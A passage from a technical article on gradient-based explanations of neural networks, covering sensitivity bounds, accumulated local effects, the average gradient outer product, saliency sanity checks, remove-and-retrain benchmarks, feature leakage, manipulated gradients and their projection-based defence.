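σ_i²·m_i²/V ≤ T_i ≤ σ_i²·ν_i/V.

The mean gradient gives a lower bound on an input's importance, and the mean squared gradient gives an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is proportional to the variance of the gradient, so the bounds are equal for a linear model, whose gradient is constant.

Because ν_i is only an upper bound on an input's importance, a small value justifies dropping the input, but a large value doesn't prove that the input matters. For f = x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2), with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the mean squared gradient is 1 for x1 and about 50 for x2, yet x1 accounts for 99.9% of the variance. Kucherenko and Iooss also warn that rankings by mean squared gradient and by share of variance can differ widely for highly non-linear models.

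The slopes are attractive because they take little computation. Backpropagation returns them for all the inputs with no more than about six times the computation of running the model once, while estimating the Sobol' indices takes extra runs for each input. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extends the upper bound to a much wider class of distributions. The derivation still requires independent inputs, but inputs in engineering data are often dependent. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists highly correlated inputs among the conditions that explanation methods handle poorly.

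### Accumulated local effects

When inputs are correlated, the question of how the output varies with x1 has several possible answers. The common partial dependence plot sets x1 to a chosen value in every row of the dataset, leaves the other inputs unchanged, and averages the outputs. If the inputs are floor area and number of rooms, this creates inputs such as a 20-square-metre flat with nine rooms. Such inputs are off-distribution, and the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary.

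Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, avoids them by averaging slopes. At each value z of input j, accumulated local effects (ALE) average the slope over only those inputs that have x_j near z, and then add up the averages along x_j:

ALE_j(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_j | x_j = z] dz − constant, with z running from the lowest value of x_j to x.

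The constant makes the curve average zero over the data. Apley, who published the final version with Jingyu Zhu in 2020, estimates the curve without derivatives, so the method also works for decision trees:

1. Divide the range of x_j into intervals.
2. For each observation in an interval, run the model with x_j at the upper end and again at the lower end, keeping the other inputs as they are, and take the difference.
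3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right and centre the curve.

Suppose x1 and x2 are each uniform between −1 and 1 but almost equal, and f = x1·x2. The partial dependence of f on x1 is flat at zero, because it pairs each x1 with every x2 in the data, and those x2 values average to zero. Averaging the outputs of observations near each x1 gives x1², but doing the same for x2 gives x2², so the same variation is counted twice. ALE averages the slopes of f in x1 instead. Each slope equals x2, so the average at x1 = z is about z, and adding up these averages gives x1²/2 plus a constant. The curve for x2 is likewise x2²/2 plus a constant, and the two curves sum to about f, apart from a constant.

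An ALE curve also keeps information that a single mean gradient loses. For f = x1², the slopes at negative and positive x1 cancel in the mean, while the curve falls and then rises. But slopes still cancel among inputs that share a value of x1. For f = x1·x2 with independent inputs, the average slope is zero at every x1, so the curve is flat. Apley's second-order effect for pairs of inputs, built from the mixed second derivative, recovers x1·x2 in full.

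The curve doesn't predict what happens to one individual, since each part of it averages over different people. In the correlated example, the ALE curve for x1 falls and then rises, but the output rises steadily with x1 when x2 is fixed at 0.5.

### The average gradient outer product

All these summaries except the second-order effect treat each input separately, so they can't show that a network responds only to a combination of inputs, such as a sum or a difference. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) can. It is the matrix

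G = E[∇f·∇fᵀ],

whose entry in row i and column j is the average of (∂f/∂x_i)·(∂f/∂x_j). A diagonal entry is the mean squared gradient of one input. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the slopes of two inputs tend to have the same sign, negative if they tend to have opposite signs, and zero if the products cancel.

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀGv is the mean squared slope of the output along v. The eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction with the largest mean squared slope. If an eigenvalue is zero, the output has zero slope along its eigenvector at every input in the set.

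Take f = (x1 + x2)²/2, with independent inputs between −1 and 1 as before. Both slopes equal x1 + x2, so every entry of G is the average of (x1 + x2)², which is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3:

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| x2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The direction (1, 1)/√2 has eigenvalue 4/3, and the direction (1, −1)/√2 has eigenvalue 0. Raising x1 while lowering x2 by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so the output depends only on x1 + x2. The diagonal entries alone can't show this, because they are also both 2/3 for the function (x1² + x2²)/√2, which depends on more than the sum. That function's off-diagonal entries are zero.

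An off-diagonal entry of G does not measure the interaction between two inputs. The entry is 3 for the linear function 3·x1 + x2, which has no interaction, and zero for x1·x2, which has one. The function x1·x2 has the same matrix as (x1² + x2²)/2, where each input acts on its own. G also does not show whether an input raises or lowers the output, because f and −f have the same matrix.

### A proposed mechanism of feature learning

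*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) relates the AGOP to a network's weights. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and the matrix WᵀW records how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of that input. The paper's Deep Neural Feature Ansatz states that in a trained network WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP with respect to the layer's input, meaning that training makes the layer amplify most strongly the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

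They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. The first-layer weights started near zero, so that their random starting values would have little effect on the comparison. In another experiment, a network detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.79% accuracy. The diagonal of the AGOP was largest around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. The network may have learned that people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up.

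Support for the ansatz as a general law is weaker. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, examine a version in which WᵀW is proportional to a power of the AGOP. They prove it, with a power of 1/L, for L-layer linear networks under certain starting conditions. They also construct non-linear networks that violate it while fitting their training data as closely as desired. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) argues that nothing in the theory of training requires the ansatz to hold. It uses the conditions that weights satisfy once training has converged to derive a different relation, which reproduces many of the same phenomena. The AGOP correctly summarizes a network's slopes whichever account of learning is right.

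### Recent uses of the matrix

Radhakrishnan and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, the Recursive Feature Machine. It starts with a kernel machine, which predicts from a new input's similarity to the training examples and can't by itself learn which features matter. The algorithm fits the machine, computes its AGOP, uses that matrix to stretch the inputs along the influential directions, and fits again. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a variant for mathematical tasks with corrupted data and lists earlier applications, including tabular prediction and steering language models. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) recommends using the algorithm as a probe, instead of a linear one, when a target depends on several directions in the data or depends on them non-linearly.

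Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, explain why the algorithm can work with little data. They consider a target that depends on d inputs only through a few weighted sums, f(x) = h(Ux), where each row of U holds the weights of one sum. By the chain rule, ∇f = Uᵀ∇h, so

G = Uᵀ·E[∇h·∇hᵀ]·U.

Every direction with a non-zero eigenvalue is then a combination of the rows of U. In the example above, U is the single row (1, 1)/√2.

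This holds for the true function, which nobody knows in practice. Zhu and colleagues prove that the AGOP of a fitted kernel machine can recover the same directions from fewer examples than the machine needs to predict well. If the target is a polynomial of degree q in d inputs, accurate prediction takes on the order of d^q examples. If its terms up to a lower degree p involve all the relevant directions, slightly more than d^p examples are enough to find them. With d = 100, q = 3 and p = 1, and ignoring constant factors, finding the directions could take 1,000 examples (d^1.5), while accurate prediction would take a million. The proof assumes that every input is −1 or 1 and that the relevant directions aren't concentrated on a few inputs.

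### Subgroups with similar gradients

When slopes vary widely over a dataset, one can divide the inputs into groups with similar slopes and average within each group. For x1·x2, the natural groups are the four combinations of input signs. The mean gradient is (1/2, 1/2) where both inputs are positive, and one or both components are negative in the other groups. The variance of each slope falls from 1/3 over the whole square to 1/12 within each group.

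The improvement in prediction is larger. The best linear function for the whole square is the constant 0, which explains none of the output's variance. In the group where both inputs are positive, the best linear function is x1/2 + x2/2 − 1/4. Four such functions, one per group, explain 15/16 (94%) of the variance. A reader can also apply them without running the network, because the signs of the inputs determine the group. Clustering the gradients would find similar groups, but someone would still have to describe them in terms of the inputs.

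The four activation patterns in the example network divide its inputs into groups, and the network computes exactly one linear function on each group. Lee and colleagues found that the linear regions of trained networks can be so small that each group would contain a single input. A useful grouping therefore has to allow some variation in the slopes within a group, and testing each group's linear function on fresh inputs shows whether the grouping allows too much.

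Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, use gradients to split tabular data, although they don't group inputs by agreement directly:

1. Fit a kernel machine to a sample of the data and compute its AGOP.
2. Take the eigenvector v with the largest eigenvalue and split the data at the median of v·x.
3. Repeat on each half until every group is small enough, typically at most 60,000 examples.
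4. Train a Recursive Feature Machine on each group, which gives each group its own AGOP.

They illustrate this with a function that depends on x1, x3 and x5 when x0 is positive and on x9, x11 and x13 otherwise. A single AGOP for all the data would mark all seven inputs as relevant. Their method split the data on x0 and found the right three inputs on each side. In New York taxi tip data, the pickup location was important in one group and less so in another. The fare code and a transit tax pushed the prediction in opposite directions in one group but not in two others.

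On the TALENT benchmark, xRFM had the lowest error over 100 regression datasets in a comparison with 31 other methods, and it ranked third on 200 classification datasets. It also did significantly better than the original Recursive Feature Machine on the regression datasets. This improvement suggests that different groups often need different features, though xRFM's other changes, such as a wider choice of kernels, may account for part of it.

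xRFM trains new models instead of describing an existing network. The model in each group is a non-linear kernel machine, so the group's AGOP doesn't give a linear rule for predicting the model's output. The splits can also miss groups whose slopes differ only in sign. For x1·x2, the two eigenvalues of the AGOP are equal, so the matrix doesn't single out a direction for the split, even though dividing the data by the signs of x1 and x2 would work well.

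*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) forms groups by class instead. It studies graph neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. For each class, Sahoo and Mishra choose ten nodes that differ as much as possible, compute integrated gradients for each, and average the absolute values. To test the method, they added an artificial feature strongly correlated with one class and retrained the networks. The feature ranked first for that class in 9 of 11 cases and in the top three in the other two, but it often ranked in the top 20 for other classes too.

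These scores summarise contributions rather than slopes. Sahoo and Mishra state that a class's scores add up to the average difference between the output and its baseline value, but taking absolute values breaks this property. For example, contributions of 2 and −1 add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 3. Nodes of the same class can also have very different gradients, so a class profile can hide as much variation as a profile of the whole dataset.

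## Whether high scores mark what the network relies on

A high gradient score for a pixel or a word invites the conclusion that the network relies on it. The conclusion follows if four statements are true:

1. The score is the slope of the output at the given input.
2. The slope holds for changes of a practical size.
3. The changes in question are ones that occur in the data.
4. A network relies on an input if its output responds to such changes.

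The first statement is true by definition. The second depends on how quickly the slopes change around the input, which anyone who can run the network can check. The last two are less certain. A partial derivative describes a change to one pixel with all the others fixed, and two real photographs rarely differ in only one pixel. A network may also respond to changes in a part of the image that had nothing to do with its decision.

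Most tests check the whole inference at once, by measuring whether high-scoring inputs behave as important inputs should. This makes a failure hard to interpret. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) points out that either the explanation or the model may be at fault. The paper is about methods such as LIME, but the same difficulty arises with gradients, and often the test itself may also be at fault.

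### Randomising the weights

If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on the image classifier Inception v3 and on smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Randomise the weights of the top layer and compute the map again.
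3. Continue downwards, block by block, until the whole network is random. For Inception v3 this takes 17 stages.
4. Compare each map with the original, using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity.

The plain gradient's maps changed substantially, but the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random.

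In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than chance on new images. Their gradients differed substantially from those of normally trained networks, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

A map that fails the weight test stays the same whatever the weights are, so it can't describe any particular network. Passing the test means much less, because even a picture that displayed a thousand of the network's weights as grey dots would pass. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so new weights automatically give a new map. Gradients pass the test, which confirms that they depend on the network but leaves open whether large gradients mark what the network relies on.

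Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute scores, but fell to about zero for signed scores almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Suppose that 80% of an image's pixels are black, with value 0, and the rest have value 1. If we multiply the pixels by two unrelated sets of random slopes, the black pixels score zero both times, so the absolute scores of the two maps have a rank correlation of about 0.98. The signed scores have a correlation of zero. The zeros are correct as contributions relative to a black baseline, but they would be the same for any network, so a bird visible in the map does not show that the network recognised one.

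*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) responds with a modified version of gradient times input. The method's maps change much more when the network's weights are randomised, and they no longer show the outline of a handwritten digit when the network has been trained on random labels. But a method that is sensitive to the weights can still rank the inputs badly.

How much a map changes also depends on how one draws the random weights, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). The paper suggests that randomising may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, some of the change in a map comes from this roughness rather than from the loss of what the network had learned. But Adebayo and colleagues found the same results with two distributions of random weights.

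They also warn that many saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network at all. Convolution can produce this resemblance even in true gradients. Take a long row of pixels with brightness 1 on the left and 0.2 on the right, and a network that adds up

max(0, 2·x_(i+1) − x_i)

over all neighbouring pairs. Away from the ends of the row, each pixel enters one pair with weight 2 and the next with weight −1, so its slope is 1 where both units are active. The only inactive unit is at the drop in brightness, because 2·0.2 − 1 is negative. The last bright pixel therefore has a slope of 2, and the first dark pixel has a slope of −1. The map marks the edge, although nobody trained this network to recognise anything. All its slopes are correct, but a person who expects edges to matter could easily take the map as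 confirmation.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A more demanding test removes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how much accuracy falls. But removing pixels produces images unlike those the network was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the unfamiliar images rather than from missing information.

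Their benchmark, remove and retrain (ROAR), trains a new network for each test:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the scores.

Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets and trained five networks for each condition. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels.

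| Pixels removed | Birdsnap | Food-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.65% | 84.54% | 76.68% |
| Random choice | 38.12% | 68.37% | 63.53% |
| Highest output of an edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% | 65.94% |
| Highest gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% | 66.75% |
| Highest SmoothGrad-Squared score | 12.40% | 8.34% | 11.09% |

The gradient did worse than random choice on all three datasets at every level of removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse on Birdsnap and Food-101, where accuracy stayed at 65.02% and 83.14%. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, did far better than any of these.

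Part of the gradient's failure comes from its sign. The ranking put the largest positive slopes first, so pixels with large negative slopes counted as the least important and stayed in the image. When Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the squared gradient, which ignores the sign, the gradient did slightly better than random choice, which is still a poor result for a method that requires access to the network.

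The result is evidence against using single-pixel slopes to find the information in an image. It is weaker evidence about what the original network relied on, because the test measures the accuracy of a different network. Suppose two inputs, x1 and x2, are always equal, and a network computes f = x1. Its gradient of (1, 0) correctly ranks x1 first. If x1 is removed, a new network can use x2 and lose no accuracy, so the correct score fails the test.

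Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend removing different fractions of the pixels, because accuracy should drop once every copy of the information is gone. They tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. With the worst possible ranking, which removes the informative features last, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone. Without retraining, it fell much earlier, so the worst ranking looked like a good one.

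Srinivas and Fleuret note that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a method removed exactly the strokes of every handwritten digit, it would leave a grey patch in the shape of each digit, and the new network could identify the digit from the patch's shape. Akhavan Rahnama adds that retraining is no longer a controlled experiment, because the outcome depends on the replacement value and on new relationships among the removed features.

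### Blurred maps and better benchmark results

A good ROAR result is no more conclusive than a bad one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) first compared two ways of choosing which pixels to remove, neither of which uses the network. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, accuracy was 70.99% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28.15% when the removed half formed a single, randomly placed rectangle. At 90% removal, the figures were 61.95% and 5.33%. Removing a solid block destroys more of a photograph than removing scattered pixels, because a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours.

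This suggests that a method can do well by making its maps blockier. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several methods, or replaced each score with the highest score nearby, and reran the benchmark. Both operations use only the map, so neither can add information about the network. Blurring lowered the accuracy, which counts as a better result, in 76 of 81 comparisons, and taking the local maximum did so in 74. On ROAD, a later benchmark intended to correct some of ROAR's problems, the counts were 78 and 76. Many of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive.

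They also construct a case in which processing a map destroys all its information about the network and still improves the ROAR result. An image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is the value of the first pixel. A map marks the first pixel in half of the cases and the second pixel in the other half, depending on the network. Removing the marked pixel leaves enough information for a new network to reach 75% accuracy. Processing then changes every map to mark the first pixel. The processed map contains no information about which network it came from, but accuracy falls to 50%, which is a better result under ROAR.

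Blurring adds no information, but it may sometimes make a map more useful by averaging out noise. The 76 improvements therefore don't show that the blurred maps describe the network less well. But this explanation doesn't apply to the random rectangle, and its effect makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues observed that this method seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

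### Planted features

Both problems are easier to avoid when the researcher knows in advance which part of the input matters. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built the dataset BlockMNIST for this purpose. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same in every image. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

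The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting the whole patterned block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks evidently didn't need that block. But their gradients were large in both blocks.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They hypothesize that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they built a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of networks trained on that version marked the digit and suppressed the pattern.

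They also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified setting where each input consists of d blocks of numbers. In each input, one of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, carries the label, and the others contain only weak noise. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of unlimited width has a solution with the largest possible margin, meaning that it keeps the least confidently classified example as far as possible from the wrong class. In this solution, the gradient of the loss has the same length in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in the rest. The gradient therefore separates blocks that sometimes carry the label from blocks that never do, but it doesn't identify the block that carries the label in a given input. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

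A linear model is enough to see why. Let the input have ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which is also the label, and the other nine are 0. The model

f(x) = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

classifies every such input correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five inputs and 0 for the others. When x3 is 1, the output of 1 comes entirely from x3, but x1 has the same gradient score.

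The score for x1 is correct, because raising x1 by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.1. But it doesn't follow that the model relies on x1 for this input, for two reasons. First, no input in the data has x3 at 1 and x1 at 0.1, so the slope describes a change that never occurs in the data. Second, the model would respond to a change in x1, but it didn't use x1 to produce this output. Measured from a baseline of zero, x1 contributes 0 and x3 contributes 1. Contributions would separate the blocks of BlockMNIST less clearly, because the patterned block isn't blank.

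On ordinary image datasets nobody knows which pixels matter, so Shah and colleagues returned to retraining. They rank pixels by the size of the slope, which avoids the problem with signs. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the accuracy of a network trained on only the top k% of pixels minus the accuracy of one trained on only the bottom k%. A random ranking scores zero on average.

For simple networks on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive. On Fashion-MNIST, it was mostly no better than for a random ranking. For standard residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest slopes were more informative than those with the largest. Because DiffROAR relies on retraining, the objections to ROAR apply to it as well, including the effect of scattered and solid masks. They don't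 apply to BlockMNIST, where the researchers changed the irrelevant block and observed the original network.

Gradients pass some tests with planted features. They identified the inserted tokens in most of Bastings and colleagues' tests on the language model BERT. Shah and colleagues cite Yang and Kim's finding that several more elaborate methods are more likely than the plain gradient to mark irrelevant features as important.

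### Gradients of adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. On BlockMNIST, networks trained this way had the same 99.99% accuracy as standard networks, but their gradients marked only the digit. They also had better DiffROAR results than standard networks on all four ordinary datasets, and allowing larger changes during training improved these results further. For simple networks on SVHN with k at 10%, the advantage was roughly 10 to 30 percentage points.

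Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training suppresses leakage in practice, but the ten-number example suggests one mechanism. Consider a second model,

g(x) = s(x1) + … + s(x5), with s(z) = max(0, z − 0.5) − max(0, −z − 0.5).

The function s is flat between −0.5 and 0.5 and has a slope of 1 outside that range. When x3 is 1 and the other inputs are 0, the gradient of g is 1 for x3 and 0 for every other input, so it marks only the correct input.

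Suppose an adversary can change each number by up to 0.35, the limit that Shah and colleagues used on data of this kind. Lowering all five relevant numbers reduces f from 1 to 1 − 5·0.35 = −0.75, so f predicts the wrong class. The same attack reduces g only from 0.5 to 0.15, because one change lowers g and the other four fall in the flat part of s. A network that has to withstand such attacks must avoid responding to inputs that carry no signal in the current example.

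The gradient therefore indicates what a network relies on more reliably for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones. But a map from an adversarially trained network can't replace the map of a standard network. In the example, f responds to x1, and a map taken from g would not show this.

### Changing the network only away from the data

The models f and g classify every input in the data identically, but their gradients differ. Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can therefore alter a network to change its gradient maps while keeping its classifications of the data the same. This differs from the attacks that change a map by altering the image.

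Heo and others (2019) trained networks to shift the most relevant pixels in their explanations to other positions, or to raise the total relevance of a chosen region, with very little loss of accuracy. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) credit them with the idea of manipulating the model, explain why this is possible, and prove that accuracy need not fall at all.

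They assume that the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input has. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and real photographs vary in many fewer ways. The argument then has three steps:

1. Let q be a smooth function that is zero everywhere on the surface. Adding q to a network changes none of its outputs on the data, so the training and test errors stay the same.
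2. Moving along the surface leaves q at zero, so the slopes of q in those directions are zero.
3. In directions that leave the surface, q can have any slopes. The gradient of the new network can therefore take any chosen values in those directions.

If the data vary in d directions and the input has D dimensions, the network's outputs on the data fix only d of the D slopes. Anders and colleagues rescale the slopes to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and prove that a manipulated gradient can match any target map with an average squared error of at most d/D. With 100 directions of variation and 150,528 pixel values, this bound would be less than 0.001. Adding q can change the probabilities for inputs away from the data, whereas shifting all logits by the same function leaves the probabilities unchanged everywhere.

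Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender, coded as 1 or −1, and by income. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, on comparable scales, and they reveal the discrimination at once. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The expression 0.4·income − taxes is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add it to the score 1,000 times over without changing any decision:

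| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gradient | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated gradient | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |

The slopes for income and taxes are now so large that gender appears negligible next to them, but they cancel whenever income and taxes change together, as they always do in the data. One more unit of income brings 0.4 more units of tax, so the score rises by 400.1 − 0.4·1,000 = 0.1, as before.

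No such formula is available for neural networks and curved surfaces, so Anders and colleagues train a copy of the network with two penalties, one for departing from the original outputs and one for departing from the target map. They report that the copy also matches both on test images.

The manipulated gradient is still a correct list of slopes. It misleads only someone who assumes the slopes describe changes that occur among applicants. An auditor could expose the trick by trying an input slightly off the surface, because a rounding error of 0.01 in the tax figure would change the bank model's raw score by 10. Real measurements usually contain such errors, so the data often constrain the slopes off the surface, though only weakly.

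The problem can arise without dishonesty, because the starting weights and other chance factors in training help determine these slopes in an ordinary network.

### Projecting gradients onto the data

Anders and colleagues propose to keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface. In the bank's example, the direction that leaves the surface is n = (0, 0.4, −1). Removing the part of a gradient v that points along n gives

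v − [(v·n)/(n·n)]·n.

For the original gradient, v·n is 0.04 and n·n is 1.16, so the projected gradient is about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). The manipulated gradient differs from the original only by 1,000·n, which the projection removes, so its projected gradient is the same. Gender again has by far the largest score.

Projection gives taxes a positive score, even though the original model did not use them, because taxes rise with income. An ordinary gradient score describes a change in one input while the others stay fixed, whereas the projected scores predict the effect of changing income and taxes together. For one unit of income and the 0.4 units of tax that come with it, the predicted effect is 0.086 + 0.4·0.034, or about 0.1.

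Anders and colleagues report that projection makes several explanation methods significantly more robust, in theory and in experiments. The difficulty is finding the surface, which is obvious for an exact tax rule but has to be estimated from examples for photographs. A small error in the estimate could matter a lot when the manipulated slopes are large. In the bank's case, an error of one degree in the estimated direction would leave a false gradient of length 19, compared with gender's slope of 0.9.

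Projection might also reduce leakage in BlockMNIST. Small changes within that dataset alter the digit's strokes but never the fixed pattern, so the projected gradient should be close to zero in the patterned block. But projection can't recover the importance of an input whose effect has saturated, because a slope of zero remains zero after projection.

### Agreement with human annotation

Many studies avoid these complications by comparing maps with outlines drawn by people. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (May 2026), Cedro and Chlebus used such outlines to test whether larger networks have better explanations. They compared 11 image classifiers, with 6.9 million to 302.8 million parameters, on two sets of chest X-rays and a set of pet photographs. For each network, they produced maps with five methods, including plain gradients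 and integrated gradients, and repeated the work with three random seeds.

One of their measures compares a map's ranking of the pixels with the annotated region. The other, which they introduce, uses the share of positive scores inside the region and of negative scores outside it. In most comparisons, deeper networks with more parameters did no better, and smaller ones often matched or exceeded them. Pretraining on other images usually improved the predictions and made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it did not consistently improve localisation. Some networks predicted well even though their localisation precision was close to zero.

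Cedro and Chlebus define explanation quality as agreement with the annotated region, so their results don't show whether large or small networks have more faithful maps. An annotator marks where a person would look, but the network may use something else. The lipstick detector that Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained depended more on the eyes than on the lips. A faithful map of that network would score badly against an outline of the lips, while an unfaithful map that highlighted the lips could score perfectly.

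The same problem arises outside images. Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, trained networks to recognise properties of three-dimensional shapes from long series of integers. One of these properties depends on the determinant of a matrix. By comparing gradient scores with other measures of importance, they found that the network in some tasks used the matrix's smallest eigenvalue as a proxy instead. A mathematician who marked the determinant as the correct answer would have rejected an accurate explanation. (Their gradient scores describe a second network, which they trained to reproduce the classifier's logits from known mathematical features, so the evidence about the classifier is indirect.)

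A map can also agree with the annotations without reflecting anything about the network. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a fixed bright spot in the centre of every map would overlap with many outlines of pets. Larger annotated regions are also easier to match by chance. The annotated region covers 29.7% of the average pet photograph but only 1.4% of the average X-ray in the collapsed-lung set, so a map with randomly placed scores would do about twenty times better on the pets.

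When an accurate network's maps miss the annotated region, either the network uses something outside the region or the maps are misleading. The annotation alone can't show which is true, but changing the image can. Shah and colleagues, for example, set the patterned block to zero and found that the predictions didn't change. On an X-ray, one could replace the annotated area with healthy tissue from another scan, which would look more natural than a black patch, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

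## What a reader can predict from the scores

Many people who read feature scores hope to use them to predict what a network would do with a changed input, such as an X-ray with one part replaced, without rerunning the network. The scores (3, 1) for the example network at (1, 1) aren't enough for this. To predict the output at (1.2, 1.1), a reader must also know that the scores are slopes, that the output at (1, 1) is 2, and that the slopes still hold at the new point.

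### Rule, scope and error

A list of scores becomes a description of a network when it comes with

- a prediction rule, which turns any input into a predicted output
- a scope, which is the set of inputs the rule is meant for
- a stated error, which is how far the predictions can be from the network's outputs within the scope.

For the example network, the gradient at (1, 1) gives the rule 2 + 3·(x1 − 1) + (x2 − 1). The rule is exact if neither input moves by more than 1/3, but its error can reach 1 if each can move by up to 1/2. The descriptions for these two regions have the same scores and rule but different maximum errors. A user who needs predictions to within 0.1 can rely on the rule only in the smaller region.

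Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare such explanations to scientific models. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most engineering, but it fails at very large and very small scales, and GPS would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. Engineers can use Newtonian physics safely because they know where it fails. Someone given a simplified model of a network also needs to know where it fails, but Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that research on explainable AI generally avoids testing its models or working out their limits. They describe a trade-off between a model's simplicity, the size of its domain and its accuracy within that domain.

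The gradient has been described as a model fitted to a domain of size zero, with limited predictive power. This correctly describes how the gradient is defined, but the gradient can still be accurate over a larger domain. A reader can't determine the size of that domain from the gradient alone, so someone has to measure it.

As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues favour contrastive explanations, which give another input and the output it would have produced. For the example network, one such explanation is that if x1 had been 2/3 instead of 1, the output would have been 1 instead of 2. Running the network confirms this with no approximation error. But the explanation covers only one alternative input, which may not be the one the reader cares about.

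### Checking an explanation at a second input

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, measure whether an explanation given for one input leads to correct predictions for others. They consider a classifier that gives each input x a label f(x) and an explanation method that gives it an explanation e(x). The inputs follow a distribution μ, which represents the data that the classifier will meet in use. They define two measures:

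- The consistency at x is the probability that f(x′) = f(x) when x′ comes from μ and has the same explanation, e(x′) = e(x).
- The sufficiency at x is the probability that f(x′) = f(x) when x′ comes from μ and e(x) applies to it, whatever its own explanation is.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency is high if the classifier gives the same label to other photographs with that explanation. Sufficiency is high if it gives that label to other photographs that contain a zebra, including those with a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree". Both measures depend on μ, the distribution of inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation of an animal recogniser could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

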